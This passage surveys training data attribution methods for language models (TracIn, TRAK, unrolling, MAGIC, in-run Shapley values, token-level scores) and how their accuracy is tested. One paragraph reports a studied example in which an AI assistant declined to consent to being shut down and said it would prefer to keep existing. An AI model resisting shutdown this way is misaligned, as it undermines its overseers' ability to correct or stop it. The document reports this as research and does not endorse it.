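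Few developers keep the weights from every update, so the practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(s, q) = η₁ g_q(θ₁) · g_s(θ₁) + … + η_k g_q(θ_k) · g_s(θ_k)

This assumes that, between checkpoints, training uses every passage once and the learning rate stays constant. The first assumption fails for a language model that trains on most of its text only once or twice. Suppose a passage appears once, at update 5,000, and the terms for the checkpoints at updates 2,000, 6,000, 10,000 and 14,000 are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The best estimate of what the passage did is 0.4, from the first checkpoint after it appeared. The full sum, 0.8, estimates what the passage would have done if the model had trained on it at all four points. Garima and colleagues accept this hypothetical reading, which also lets one score text that was never in the training data.

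The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. In a network trained on small photographs, scores from an early checkpoint highlighted mislabelled deer and frogs, while scores from a later one highlighted mislabelled trucks. For the digits, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full scores better than those from the last checkpoint, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

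TracIn computes a gradient for each passage at every checkpoint, without using curvature. Scoring a whole training text at five checkpoints would take about as much computation as training on it five times.

TracIn also gives credit to passages that a removal test would not. Each of the five passages about Anya's birthday gets a positive score if the update on it lowered the loss on the question. The passage keeps its full score even if most of that drop later fades, and the texts that undid the drop get negative scores.

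### Datamodels and TRAK

A more direct approach is to learn the effects of passages from many real training runs. *Datamodels* (2022) trains models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear regression that predicts a model's output on one question from the list of texts it trained on:

predicted output = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Here x_i is 1 if the subset contained text i and 0 otherwise, w_i is the estimated effect of including that text, and c is a constant. On a set of small photographs, the predictions for new subsets almost perfectly matched the average output of retrained networks.

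The method assumes that the effects of sentences add up, but it assumes nothing about gradients or curvature. Additivity can fail, as with the two sentences that each state Anya's birth month. If either one is enough for a right answer, and models train on random halves of the text, the best linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 0.5 and sets c to 0.25.

| Sentences in the training text | Actual score | Predicted score |
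|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

Ordinary regression also needs at least as many runs as there are texts, unless one assumes that most effects are zero. A language model's training text contains too many sentences for that many runs to be practical.

*TRAK* (2023) estimates similar effects from one finished model or a few. It treats the model's output as a linear function of the weights near their final values, which turns training into a logistic regression. The effect of removing an example then has a simple approximate formula:

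score(s, q) = φ_q · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_s × (1 − p_s)

Here φ_s and φ_q are shortened versions of the gradients of the model's output on the training example and on the question, Φ is the table of φ for all training examples, and p_s is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on s. The inverse of ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the inverse curvature. The last factor is the prediction error, so examples the model already predicts well score close to zero.

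TRAK shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a table of random numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. A gradient for a billion weights takes 2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the gradients for the 12 million windows of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training would fill about 24 petabytes. Shortened to 4,096 numbers each, they would fit in 100 gigabytes. The program still has to compute every gradient once. TRAK has been run on image classifiers and on the language models BERT and mT5. Its reliability depends on how well the linear approximation fits the model.

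### Following a change to the end of training

TracIn leaves out what happens to a passage's effect after the update. Unrolling follows the effect through every later update. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for leaving a passage out of one update, at step t, in a run of T updates:

change in the question's loss ≈ η_t g_q · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) g_s

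Here g_s is the passage's share of the batch gradient at step t, g_q is the question's gradient at the end of training, and each H is the curvature of the loss on a later batch. This estimates what a twin run would show if the passage were missing from one update.

Each factor in brackets describes how a later update shrinks or enlarges the change. With a learning rate of 0.1, a change to a weight with curvature 2 shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 per update, so about 11 percent is left after ten updates. With a curvature of 0.001, about 90 percent is left after a thousand updates. A passage's effect should therefore fade quickly where other text constrains the weights and last much longer elsewhere.

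To compare the methods, suppose a passage has a gradient of 1 for some weight in each of K = 100 updates, with a learning rate of η = 0.1. TracIn adds up the steps, which gives ηK = 10. An influence function gives 1/h, where h is the curvature. This is the displacement at which the other text would eventually balance the passage's pull on the weight. Unrolling gives (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h if the curvature stays constant.

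| Curvature h | Sum of steps (TracIn) | Final balance (influence function) | Unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.95 |

Influence functions are right where curvature is high, while TracIn greatly overestimates the passage's contribution. Where curvature is low, the weight would need much longer to reach its balance point, so TracIn is nearly right and the influence function's estimate is 100 times too large.

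The full calculation would take too much computation for a large model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced a version called SOURCE that takes less. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as steady and independent of each other within each segment, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. The long product then reduces to a formula of the kind above for each segment. SOURCE needs a separate curvature estimate for every segment, but its score can reflect when in training the passage appeared and how the learning rate changed.

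Most unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent, but nearly all language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that also tracks how the change affects the optimizer's two running averages. For both optimizers, they report that the computation needed to score all passages grows in proportion to the number of updates.

### Exact slopes

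With enough computation, one can avoid these approximations and compute the slope exactly. *MAGIC* (2025) does this for attribution. If w_s is the weight that the loss on passage s has in training, with a normal value of 1, the score is

∂f(θ_T) / ∂w_s at w_s = 1

where θ_T is the list of final weights. A program can obtain this slope for every passage at once by applying the chain rule backwards through the whole training run, much as an ordinary backward pass goes through the layers of a network.

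The calculation is difficult because it needs the model's state at every update, in reverse order. For OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, each state would take about 12 gigabytes, counting the weights and Adam's two averages at four bytes per number. All 23,852 states would fill nearly 290 terabytes.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) solves the storage problem with an algorithm called REPLAY. The algorithm divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. When it needs the states within a segment, it repeats the training from that saved state, dividing the segment further in the same way. For a run of T updates, it stores on the order of k log_k T states and performs about T log_k T additional updates. With k = 10, OLMo's mid-training would need roughly 44 saved states and 104,000 additional updates, more than four times as many updates as the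 original run. Estimating contributions to a different output requires another backward calculation.

Every repeated stretch of training must reproduce the original exactly, which requires controlling all randomness. An outsider could rarely meet this condition. Even Banaei and colleagues, who knew the order of OLMo's data, used different hardware and software settings from the original run.

Even an exact slope applies to only one seed and one order of data, and using it to predict the effect of removing data assumes that the effect is linear. *MAGIC* reports that its predictions get worse as more of the data is removed.

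### Shapley values within one run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) adapts Shapley's rule for dividing credit so that it needs no retraining. It treats each update as a separate game in which the players are the passages in the batch. The value of a group of passages is how much the loss on the question would have dropped if the update had used only that group. A passage's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all updates.

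To first order, the texts in a batch contribute independently, so the order in which they join makes no difference. The Shapley value for one update is then η g_q · g_s, where g_s is again the passage's share of the batch gradient. This is TracIn's formula applied at every update instead of at saved checkpoints. The second-order version also includes the way texts interact:

φ(s) = η g_q · g_s − (η²/2) g_s · H_q g_B

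Here H_q is the curvature of the question's loss and g_B is the gradient of the whole batch. If several texts in a batch push the weights the same way and the question's loss levels off in that direction, the second term reduces the credit each text gets.

In a test with GPT-2 small and the Pile, a large collection of text, computing first-order scores added little to the training time, and computing second-order scores roughly doubled it. Both were more than 30 times faster than a direct implementation because they used dot products computed from the activations and error signals of an ordinary backward pass, without building a separate gradient for every text.

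The developer has to choose the question before training starts, because the program compares the question's gradient with the batch at every update. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) calls this a key limitation. A developer who notices an odd answer after training would have to repeat the run to trace it with this method.

These values also differ from the Shapley values that retraining would give, which split the credit equally between the two sentences about Anya's birthday. In a single run, the sentence that comes first may get nearly all the credit, because the model's error is large at that point and has already shrunk by the time the model trains on the second. The scores apply only to that run, and a different data order could reverse them.

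### Splitting a score into tokens and sentences

Most of these methods score a document or a whole window. Because a gradient is a sum over token positions, one can divide the score further. With g_{ℓ,t} for the part of the passage's gradient that arises in layer ℓ at position t, the version that Grosse and colleagues use is

influence of s on f = −the sum over ℓ and t of ∇f_ℓ · (G_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ g_{ℓ,t}

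A sentence's score is the sum of the terms for its positions, and a document's score is the sum of its sentences' scores.

The highest-scoring tokens are not always the ones a reader would expect. A model predicts each token from the position before it, so a document that teaches the name George Washington may have its highest score at "President", the word before "George". If attention gathers information at a punctuation mark, that mark may also score highly. Grosse and colleagues found the token scores useful for locating the relevant part of a document, but learned little from whether a particular token's score was positive or negative.

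One can also split the score among the tokens the model was predicting, giving each token the part that comes from the gradient of its own loss. The two splits can give different results. Suppose a document consists of "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", followed by "She holds a party every October", and has a score of 0.8 for the question about Anya's birth month. The numbers below are invented.

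| Where the loss arises | Update at positions in the first sentence | Update at positions in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the first sentence | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicting the second sentence | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The zero is there because a model can't use later text to predict earlier text. The birthday sentence scores 0.7 if we add by position and 0.5 if we add by predicted token.

Neither number measures the effect of deleting the birthday sentence. The model predicted "October" in the party sentence with the birthday sentence in its context, so its error there was small. Without the birthday sentence, the error would be larger and the model would learn more from the party sentence. If the party sentence's score rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the document's score would fall only from 0.8 to 0.6, a drop of 0.2, which is far less than either number.

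The problem largely disappears for the last sentence in a window, because deleting it leaves every earlier prediction unchanged. Without the party sentence, the document's score falls by exactly the 0.3 that comes from predicting that sentence. For any earlier sentence, estimating its contribution requires deleting it, computing the gradient of the shortened document and comparing the new score with the original. This takes only one more gradient per sentence, but the result is still an attribution score rather than a measured effect.

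Grosse and colleagues tried to approximate the deletion of a token more closely by treating its two roles separately. To erase it as a token to predict, they removed its loss. To erase it as context, they set the numbers that represent it in the model's input to zero, which they did not find satisfying. In a document that directly answered the question of what water is composed of, "water" had the highest score as context and "hydrogen" had the highest as a token to predict.

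Scoring predicted tokens takes little compute because influence is symmetric. One can move the weights slightly in the direction that makes the answer more likely and measure how the loss on each training token changes, instead of computing the gradient of every passage. Two forward passes, one before the move and one after, are enough to score all the tokens in a document.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, build a whole method on this reversal. They take ten training steps that make a generated text more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely. A training passage x then gets the score

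|ℓ(x, θ₋) − ℓ(x, θ₊)|

where ℓ is the average loss per token and θ₋ and θ₊ are the two sets of changed weights. The passage can be of any length, including a single sentence. The absolute value hides whether the passage made the text more or less likely, and a sentence scored without its document has lost the context it had in training. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models of the GPT-2 design, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and another on 2 million tokens of literature.

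### What the scores show in large models

Grosse and colleagues found that a few training sequences have much higher scores than the rest. For most of their questions, the highest scores followed a power law, in which sequences become rarer by the same factor each time the score doubles. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the question. These shares ignore negative scores, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that influence is more concentrated than the shares indicate.

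Even the highest scores were small. A score of 1 means adding a copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1 nat, which multiplies its probability by 2.7. In eight questions examined in the 52-billion-weight model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. A score of 0.1 means the added copy would make the answer about 10 percent more likely. If an answer has 25 tokens and each carries 2 nats of information, the total is 50 nats, or the sum of 500 scores of 0.1. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the work, concludes that the models do not appear to recite individual training examples token by token.

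This is good evidence that none of the sequences searched was decisive on its own for these answers, but it doesn't show that single passages never matter. The score estimates the effect of adding one more copy of a passage to a finished model. If the model has already learned a fact well, the passages it learned the fact from all have small gradients and can have low scores. Most of the questions also concerned widely discussed subjects, such as inflation, the first US president and the dangers of AI, so many passages probably contributed to each answer. Fewer would be likely to contribute to an answer about Anya's birthday.

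The kind of text that scored high changed with model size. In one example, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-weight model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about other subjects, including Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top sequences included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks why the crew must leave, and a story about a man struggling to survive in the desert.

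A word problem about selling hair clips gave a similar result. The smaller model's top sequence came from a legal dispute over clips on an elevator cable, while one of the larger model's top sequences was a worked arithmetic problem about the average number of friends. English text also had more influence on larger models when the same question was in Korean or Turkish. For simple facts, by contrast, the top sequences usually contained the answer at every model size.

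Grosse and colleagues filtered these examples to remove sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because such sequences often seemed irrelevant. It is unclear whether their scores were errors or real effects. The comparison across model sizes is still informative because the researchers applied the same filter to all models.

Word order had a large effect on the scores. For the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the invented answer "Zorald Pfaff", training sentences scored highly if the name came after the description, even if they were worded differently. If the name came first, the score dropped sharply, and removing the description made no further difference. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent the text it has read and its upper layers form detailed predictions, so learning to predict a name changes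 different weights from learning to use it as context. They caution that the scores describe small changes around the finished weights, and that full training might still teach a model to connect the two orders.

### Software in 2026

Several free libraries now run these methods on large language models. Kronfluence computes influence functions with EK-FAC, can spread the work over many processors and gives scores for single tokens. LogIX records shortened gradients while a model trains. Bergson stores full or shortened gradients so users can reuse them for later questions, and it works with a widely used training program from Hugging Face. These descriptions come from *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing library of the same name.

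dattri-LLM can compute plain gradient dot products, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions, as well as the version of unrolling for AdamW. It can collect gradients during ordinary training without changes to the training code. For each layer, it either builds the full gradient or keeps only the activations and error signals that determine it, whichever makes the calculation cheaper. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the full gradient has 16.8 million numbers. The activations and error signals for a 25-token sentence have only 256,000, and because the library can keep them separate for each token, it can also produce token scores.

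Liu and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four H200 processors, and report that it ran on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor. Each run scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. OLMo 2 1B's mid-training alone used roughly 190,000 times as much text, so searching a complete training collection is still much more work than running the method on a large model.

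## Whether the estimates are right, down to the sentence

An attribution score predicts what would happen if the training text changed, so researchers can test it by changing the text. Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that influence functions in neural networks describe a small change to the finished model, with a penalty keeping it close to its current state, rather than the result of retraining without some of the text.

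A model with one weight shows the difference. Suppose full training would bring the weight to 1.0 with the passage and to 0.9 without it, but the developer stopped at 0.8. If training resumes without the passage, the weight rises to 0.9, because the model is still learning from the other text. Under the penalty, the other text keeps the weight near 0.8 instead of raising it, so removing the passage lowers it to 0.7. An influence function estimates this second change, −0.1. Here that equals the difference between the two fully trained models, which is not guaranteed in a real network. If a damping term as large as the curvature is added, the estimate shrinks to −0.05.

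### The linear datamodeling score

Most tests remove many texts at once, because chance differences between runs often hide the effect of a single text. *TRAK* introduced the usual measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The experimenter draws random subsets of the training text, trains models on each, and records their output on a question. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the texts in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, averaged over many questions. It is 1 if both rank the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

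For example, suppose passages A and B both state Anya's birth month, while C and D are about other things. The attribution scores for A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The experimenter trains a model on each pair of passages (the results are invented).

| Passages | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability of "October" | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1 | −0.70 | 3 |
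| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | −0.65 | 1 |
| A, D | 0.5 | 3 | −0.72 | 4 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 4 | −0.68 | 2 |
| B, D | 0.3 | 5 | −0.75 | 5 |
| C, D | 0.1 | 6 | −2.30 | 6 |

The ranks differ by 2, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0. With n subsets and rank differences d, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 10 / 210 ≈ 0.71

This looks respectable, but the scores don't show that A and B can replace each other, which is the most important fact about these passages. The scores also put the last pair only 0.2 below the one before it, while the actual gap was 1.55 nats. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that ranks don't reflect the size of a gap.

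The same paper points out that the LDS tests only sums of individual scores. Suppose a model can answer a question only if it has trained on A or B and also on C or D. The four passages are equally important, so any fair method gives them equal scores and predicts the same result for every pair. But the model would fail if trained on only A and B or only C and D, and succeed with any of the other four pairs. In one experiment with twelve groups of training data, the predictions of a method that allowed for such interactions had a correlation of 0.16 with the results. The correlation was only 0.03 when the method was reduced to one score per group.

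Chance differences between training runs lower the LDS of even a perfect method. If they add as much variance as the choice of texts does, perfect predictions have an ordinary correlation of only √(1/2), or 0.71, with the results. Averaging five runs per subset raises the correlation to √(1/1.2), or 0.91. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise, which otherwise makes scores from different experiments hard to compare.

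The test also takes a lot of computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* used 100 subsets and trained on each with several seeds, and *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) used 50 models trained on random halves of the data. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), such tests typically need hundreds or thousands of retrained models. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from small models or fine-tuning.

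### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues checked scores from unrolling against twin runs that left a passage out of a single update, and sorted the errors by source. Some errors occur because the formula doesn't match the actual training procedure, for instance when it assumes a different optimizer. Others come from treating the effect of a small change as linear. A small remainder comes from rounding and from processors that don't repeat a calculation exactly.

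The largest mismatch was the optimizer. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
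| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With the right optimizer, nearly all the remaining error came from the straight-line assumption. Each update adds a little error, more at a higher learning rate, and the errors accumulate until training ends. In the digit experiments, the scores ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested when only a few updates remained, but scores for examples from early in the run were much worse. This is discouraging for pretraining language models, which involves far more updates than these experiments and usually higher learning rates than fine-tuning.

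Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error in each score without retraining. On the digit networks, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. If this holds for language models, a developer could tell which scores to distrust.

### Tracing arithmetic through a training run

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested attribution on a capability while models were acquiring it. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on a mixture of half web text and half invented arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four kinds, with equal numbers of tokens:

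- worked examples, which start from 17, multiply by 2 to get 34 and add 6 to get 40, in the same format as the test;
- primitive facts, which are separate sums such as 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418;
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in English;
- code traces, which write the steps as lines of a program.

The training text included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of the second type, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the sum by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them. The larger model solved all 200 after a third of its training, so it had learned to solve a type of problem that was not in its training text.

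Lee and colleagues scored every block of 512 tokens with MAGIC, the method that computes exact slopes. Over the full run of the smaller model, about 45 percent of the scores became infinite or undefined, because the numbers MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per update. Over 30,518 updates, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰.

Capping the growth produced finite scores, but these were little better than chance at predicting the effect of removing blocks. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for the other. Each figure comes from only 12 subsets, and a single rank correlation over that many has a standard error of about 0.3. The test therefore can't rule out a moderate correlation, but it gives no reason to trust the scores.

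Short stretches of training gave much better results. From each of four checkpoints of the larger model, Lee and colleagues trained for 100 updates on 25,600 new blocks and scored only those blocks. They repeated each stretch 48 times, leaving out a different random 1 percent of the blocks each time. In the table, a share of 1 means a kind of text was as common among the extreme scores as in the text as a whole.

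| Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Worked examples: share of most helpful / most harmful 5% | Web text: share of most helpful / most harmful 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 2.83 / 2.63 | 0.22 / 0.23 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 2.64 / 2.43 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 2.10 / 1.92 | 0.21 / 0.24 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 1.44 / 1.21 | 0.77 / 0.83 |

An LDS of 0.99 over random groups suggests that the scores of single blocks were also close to right on average, although nobody removed blocks one at a time. A plain dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint reached an LDS of only 0.21 and 0.13 on two stretches of the larger model's training. Its scores did not predict what happened after retraining, even though they looked sensible, with arithmetic among the helpful blocks and web text among the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues had also planned to test two stronger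 methods, SOURCE and TrackStar, but neither produced scores within their computing budget.

Accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per update, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 updates, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Smaller batches also gave worse results, and the experiment did not fully separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of updates. MAGIC computes the slope exactly, so the accuracy probably fell for the reason Deng and colleagues give, which is that the effect of removing text stops following a straight line over many updates.

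The accurate scores also predicted only small changes in the loss on test answers, not the gain of an ability. Within the stretches, the number of test problems solved changed by at most seven. At the first checkpoint, leaving out 256 blocks typically changed a loss of 0.342 nats by 0.00027 nats. If the blocks' effects are independent, a typical block changed the loss by a sixteenth of that, or about 0.00002 nats, and each block has room for nearly five worked examples.

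### Credit for a kind of text

When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with a different batch size, optimizer or damping, the rankings were barely correlated (−0.01 to 0.09). Runs with different seeds gave correlations between 0.00 and 0.08. The most influential 5 percent of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as chance would predict.

A block's high score therefore applied only to the run in which it was measured. It depended on the state of the weights when the block arrived and on the text before and after it, and the same block could help in one run and do harm in the next. This makes it hard to say that the block itself contributed to the ability. But two kinds of text, worked examples and primitive facts, were overrepresented among the extreme scores in run after run.

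But they were overrepresented at both extremes, so this doesn't show that they helped overall. To find out, Lee and colleagues deleted one kind of text at a time. They started from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems, removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest for eight passes, with three seeds per condition.

| Text removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
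| All worked examples | 0 |
| All primitive facts | 126 |
| All code traces | 139 |
| All verbal procedures | 144 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 |

The models solved nothing without worked examples, although the average score of a block of worked examples was close to zero. Both results can be true because worked examples are interchangeable, like the five passages that all state Anya's birthday. When 1 percent of the blocks is missing, plenty of other worked examples remain and it hardly matters which ones, but nothing can replace them when all are missing. The credit therefore belongs to worked examples as a group.

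Part of that credit may belong to the format of the worked examples, which were the only training text written like the test. These models depended heavily on format. On other problems, they solved up to 99 percent in a format they had trained on and at most 2 percent when the same problems were written in ordinary English. The result for primitive facts is smaller, but it is better evidence about arithmetic because those facts have neither the test's format nor its chains of steps. Even there, some of the loss could come from a change in the mixture, which was 43 percent arithmetic after deleting any of the four kinds and 50 percent after random deletion. A change in the mixture also explains why removing web text seemed to help.

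The four kinds ranked in the same order by the effect of deleting them as by their share of the most helpful blocks. A perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

Scores computed over a short stretch of training also leave out what earlier text contributed. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 updates of arithmetic. The model trained on code solved 130 problems, and the other solved 26. Scores for the arithmetic phase alone, however accurate, can't attribute any of that difference to the earlier code.

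Some single passages may still deserve credit. In this experiment, thousands of blocks could have the same effect. But if only one passage states a fact, its score might well be similar from run to run, because no other text can replace it.

### Facts with a known source

Yu and colleagues tested attribution on such facts in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from documents they had written. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. In the other, a rule assigns objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, based on a single property. Each fact appeared in up to 50 differently worded documents, and the questions used a phrasing that appeared in none of them.

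Yu and colleagues measured each method's recall. If 50 documents state a fact, recall is the share of them among the method's 50 highest-scoring documents. For the functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while the recall of influence functions with EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45. They also added decoys, which were phrased exactly like the questions and ended in the right value but described a different function. With the decoys, TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero. BM25, a simple search for shared words, did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

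Yu and colleagues looked at the scores of single tokens and found that the evidence for a fact was concentrated in a few of them, so averaging over the document hid it. Suppose a document has 200 tokens, four of which state the fact and score 1, while the rest scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The four tokens raise the document's average by 0.02, about as much as the average varies by chance. The ten highest-scoring tokens average about 0.81 with the fact and 0.62 without it, a gap of three to four times the standard deviation of that top-ten average.

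The ordinary loss hides the evidence further, because a token the model has learned well produces almost no gradient. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, with the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length:

gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

For example, suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.007, 0.003 and 0.99, and the third is correct. The errors under the ordinary loss are 0.007, 0.003 and −0.01. Under the negative log-odds they are 0.7, 0.3 and −1, so a well-learned fact counts as much as a surprising word.

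In one test with decoys and 50 documents per fact, the plain dot product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all settings, the two changes together improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. The top-scoring tokens also made more sense. For one routing rule, the ordinary loss gave the highest scores to the names of the objects and ranked a document that stated the rule 1,499th out of 1,500. The new loss gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome and ranked the document 12th.

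The new score is closer to a search for the place where the text states the fact. It no longer estimates the effect of training on the document again, which really is small for a fact the model knows well. Whether the score finds causes therefore has to be tested separately. Yu and colleagues did this with FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of real facts, by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining. With the ordinary scores, accuracy on the facts fell by 8 percent for TRAK and 30 percent for EK-FAC. The new loss increased TRAK's drop to 40 percent, and both changes together increased EK-FAC's to 46 percent. Keeping only the top tokens mattered much less here, changing the result by six points at most.

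A capability is harder to trace than an invented fact. No one can list the documents that ought to score highly for reading comprehension, so recall can't be measured. The answers in this benchmark were also single tokens, while a capability may show only over a long answer. And choosing the top tokens helps only if the evidence is concentrated in a few of them. If thousands of tokens each help a little, keeping only ten per document discards most of the evidence. There is some sign of this in the routing rules, where tracing worked best with more tokens than it did for the functions.

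### Whether influential sentences have the right property

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, applied a similar check to single sentences of ordinary text. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They then trained others on the same text without the sentences that displayed a chosen point of grammar or mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They kept the test items that only the model trained on the full text got right. For each item, they subtracted a sentence's score for the wrong version from its score for the right version, and looked at the ten sentences with the largest differences.

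| Property | Highest share of the top ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / *"There are all cars" | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?" / *"Which ran girls?" | 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / *"I'm playing anymore" | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" / *"The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

The grammar figures are for the largest model. The word search found a matching sentence every time for "himself" and "herself", but it did worse than the best attribution method on the facts.

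A sentence without the property isn't necessarily a mistake. Many were still related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself", and Dai and colleagues' retraining showed that such indirect evidence can matter a great deal. The results for facts are harder to defend. With one influence method on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19 percent mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22 percent, overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that dividing each gradient by its magnitude gave very short texts too much weight.

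The standard for facts was uncertain. Removing the relevant sentences lowered the models' accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the models could get many of the answers from other text. Each model size also had only one seed. Block rankings carried over poorly between Lee and colleagues' runs, so another seed might produce different top sentences with similar percentages.

### Agreement between methods

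We might trust the methods more if several of them picked out the same texts. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven models, each fine-tuned on five sets of examples. Some methods used gradients, some used the model's internal activations, some used a separate model that represents the meaning of a text, and some used only shared words. Each method ranked 1,000 documents for each combination of model and set of examples.

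Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little with each other, across model families and sizes. Gradient methods had almost no correlation with methods that compared meanings. Even two gradient methods, plain gradient similarity and influence functions, produced rankings with a negligible average correlation. So either at least some of these methods are wrong about which documents contributed to the model's answers, or they measure different things under the same name.

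Schoenegger and Roth argue that low correlation between methods' scores may not matter for choosing data, because a developer only needs to know which of two texts is more useful. They trained a small classifier to predict one method's choice between two documents from another method's scores, and it often succeeded for methods of the same type, including plain gradients and influence functions. But they fitted the classifier separately for each question, so it could succeed even when the two methods ranked documents in opposite orders. Guessing right 75 percent of the time from a single score requires a fairly strong correlation, positive or negative. If the average correlation is still near zero, it must be positive for some questions and negative for others. A developer who doesn't know in advance which applies could choose the worse text.

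### Choosing data with imperfect scores

The main defence of attribution is that scores can be wrong about most single texts and still help to choose among millions. Suppose scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with the texts' true value, both follow a bell curve, and a developer keeps the top 5 percent. The scores of the selected texts average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so their true value averages 0.2 × 2.06, or about 0.41, standard deviations above it. That could be a useful gain for a whole training set. But about a third of the selected texts would still be worse than average, so an author who wanted payment for one of them could not rely on its score.

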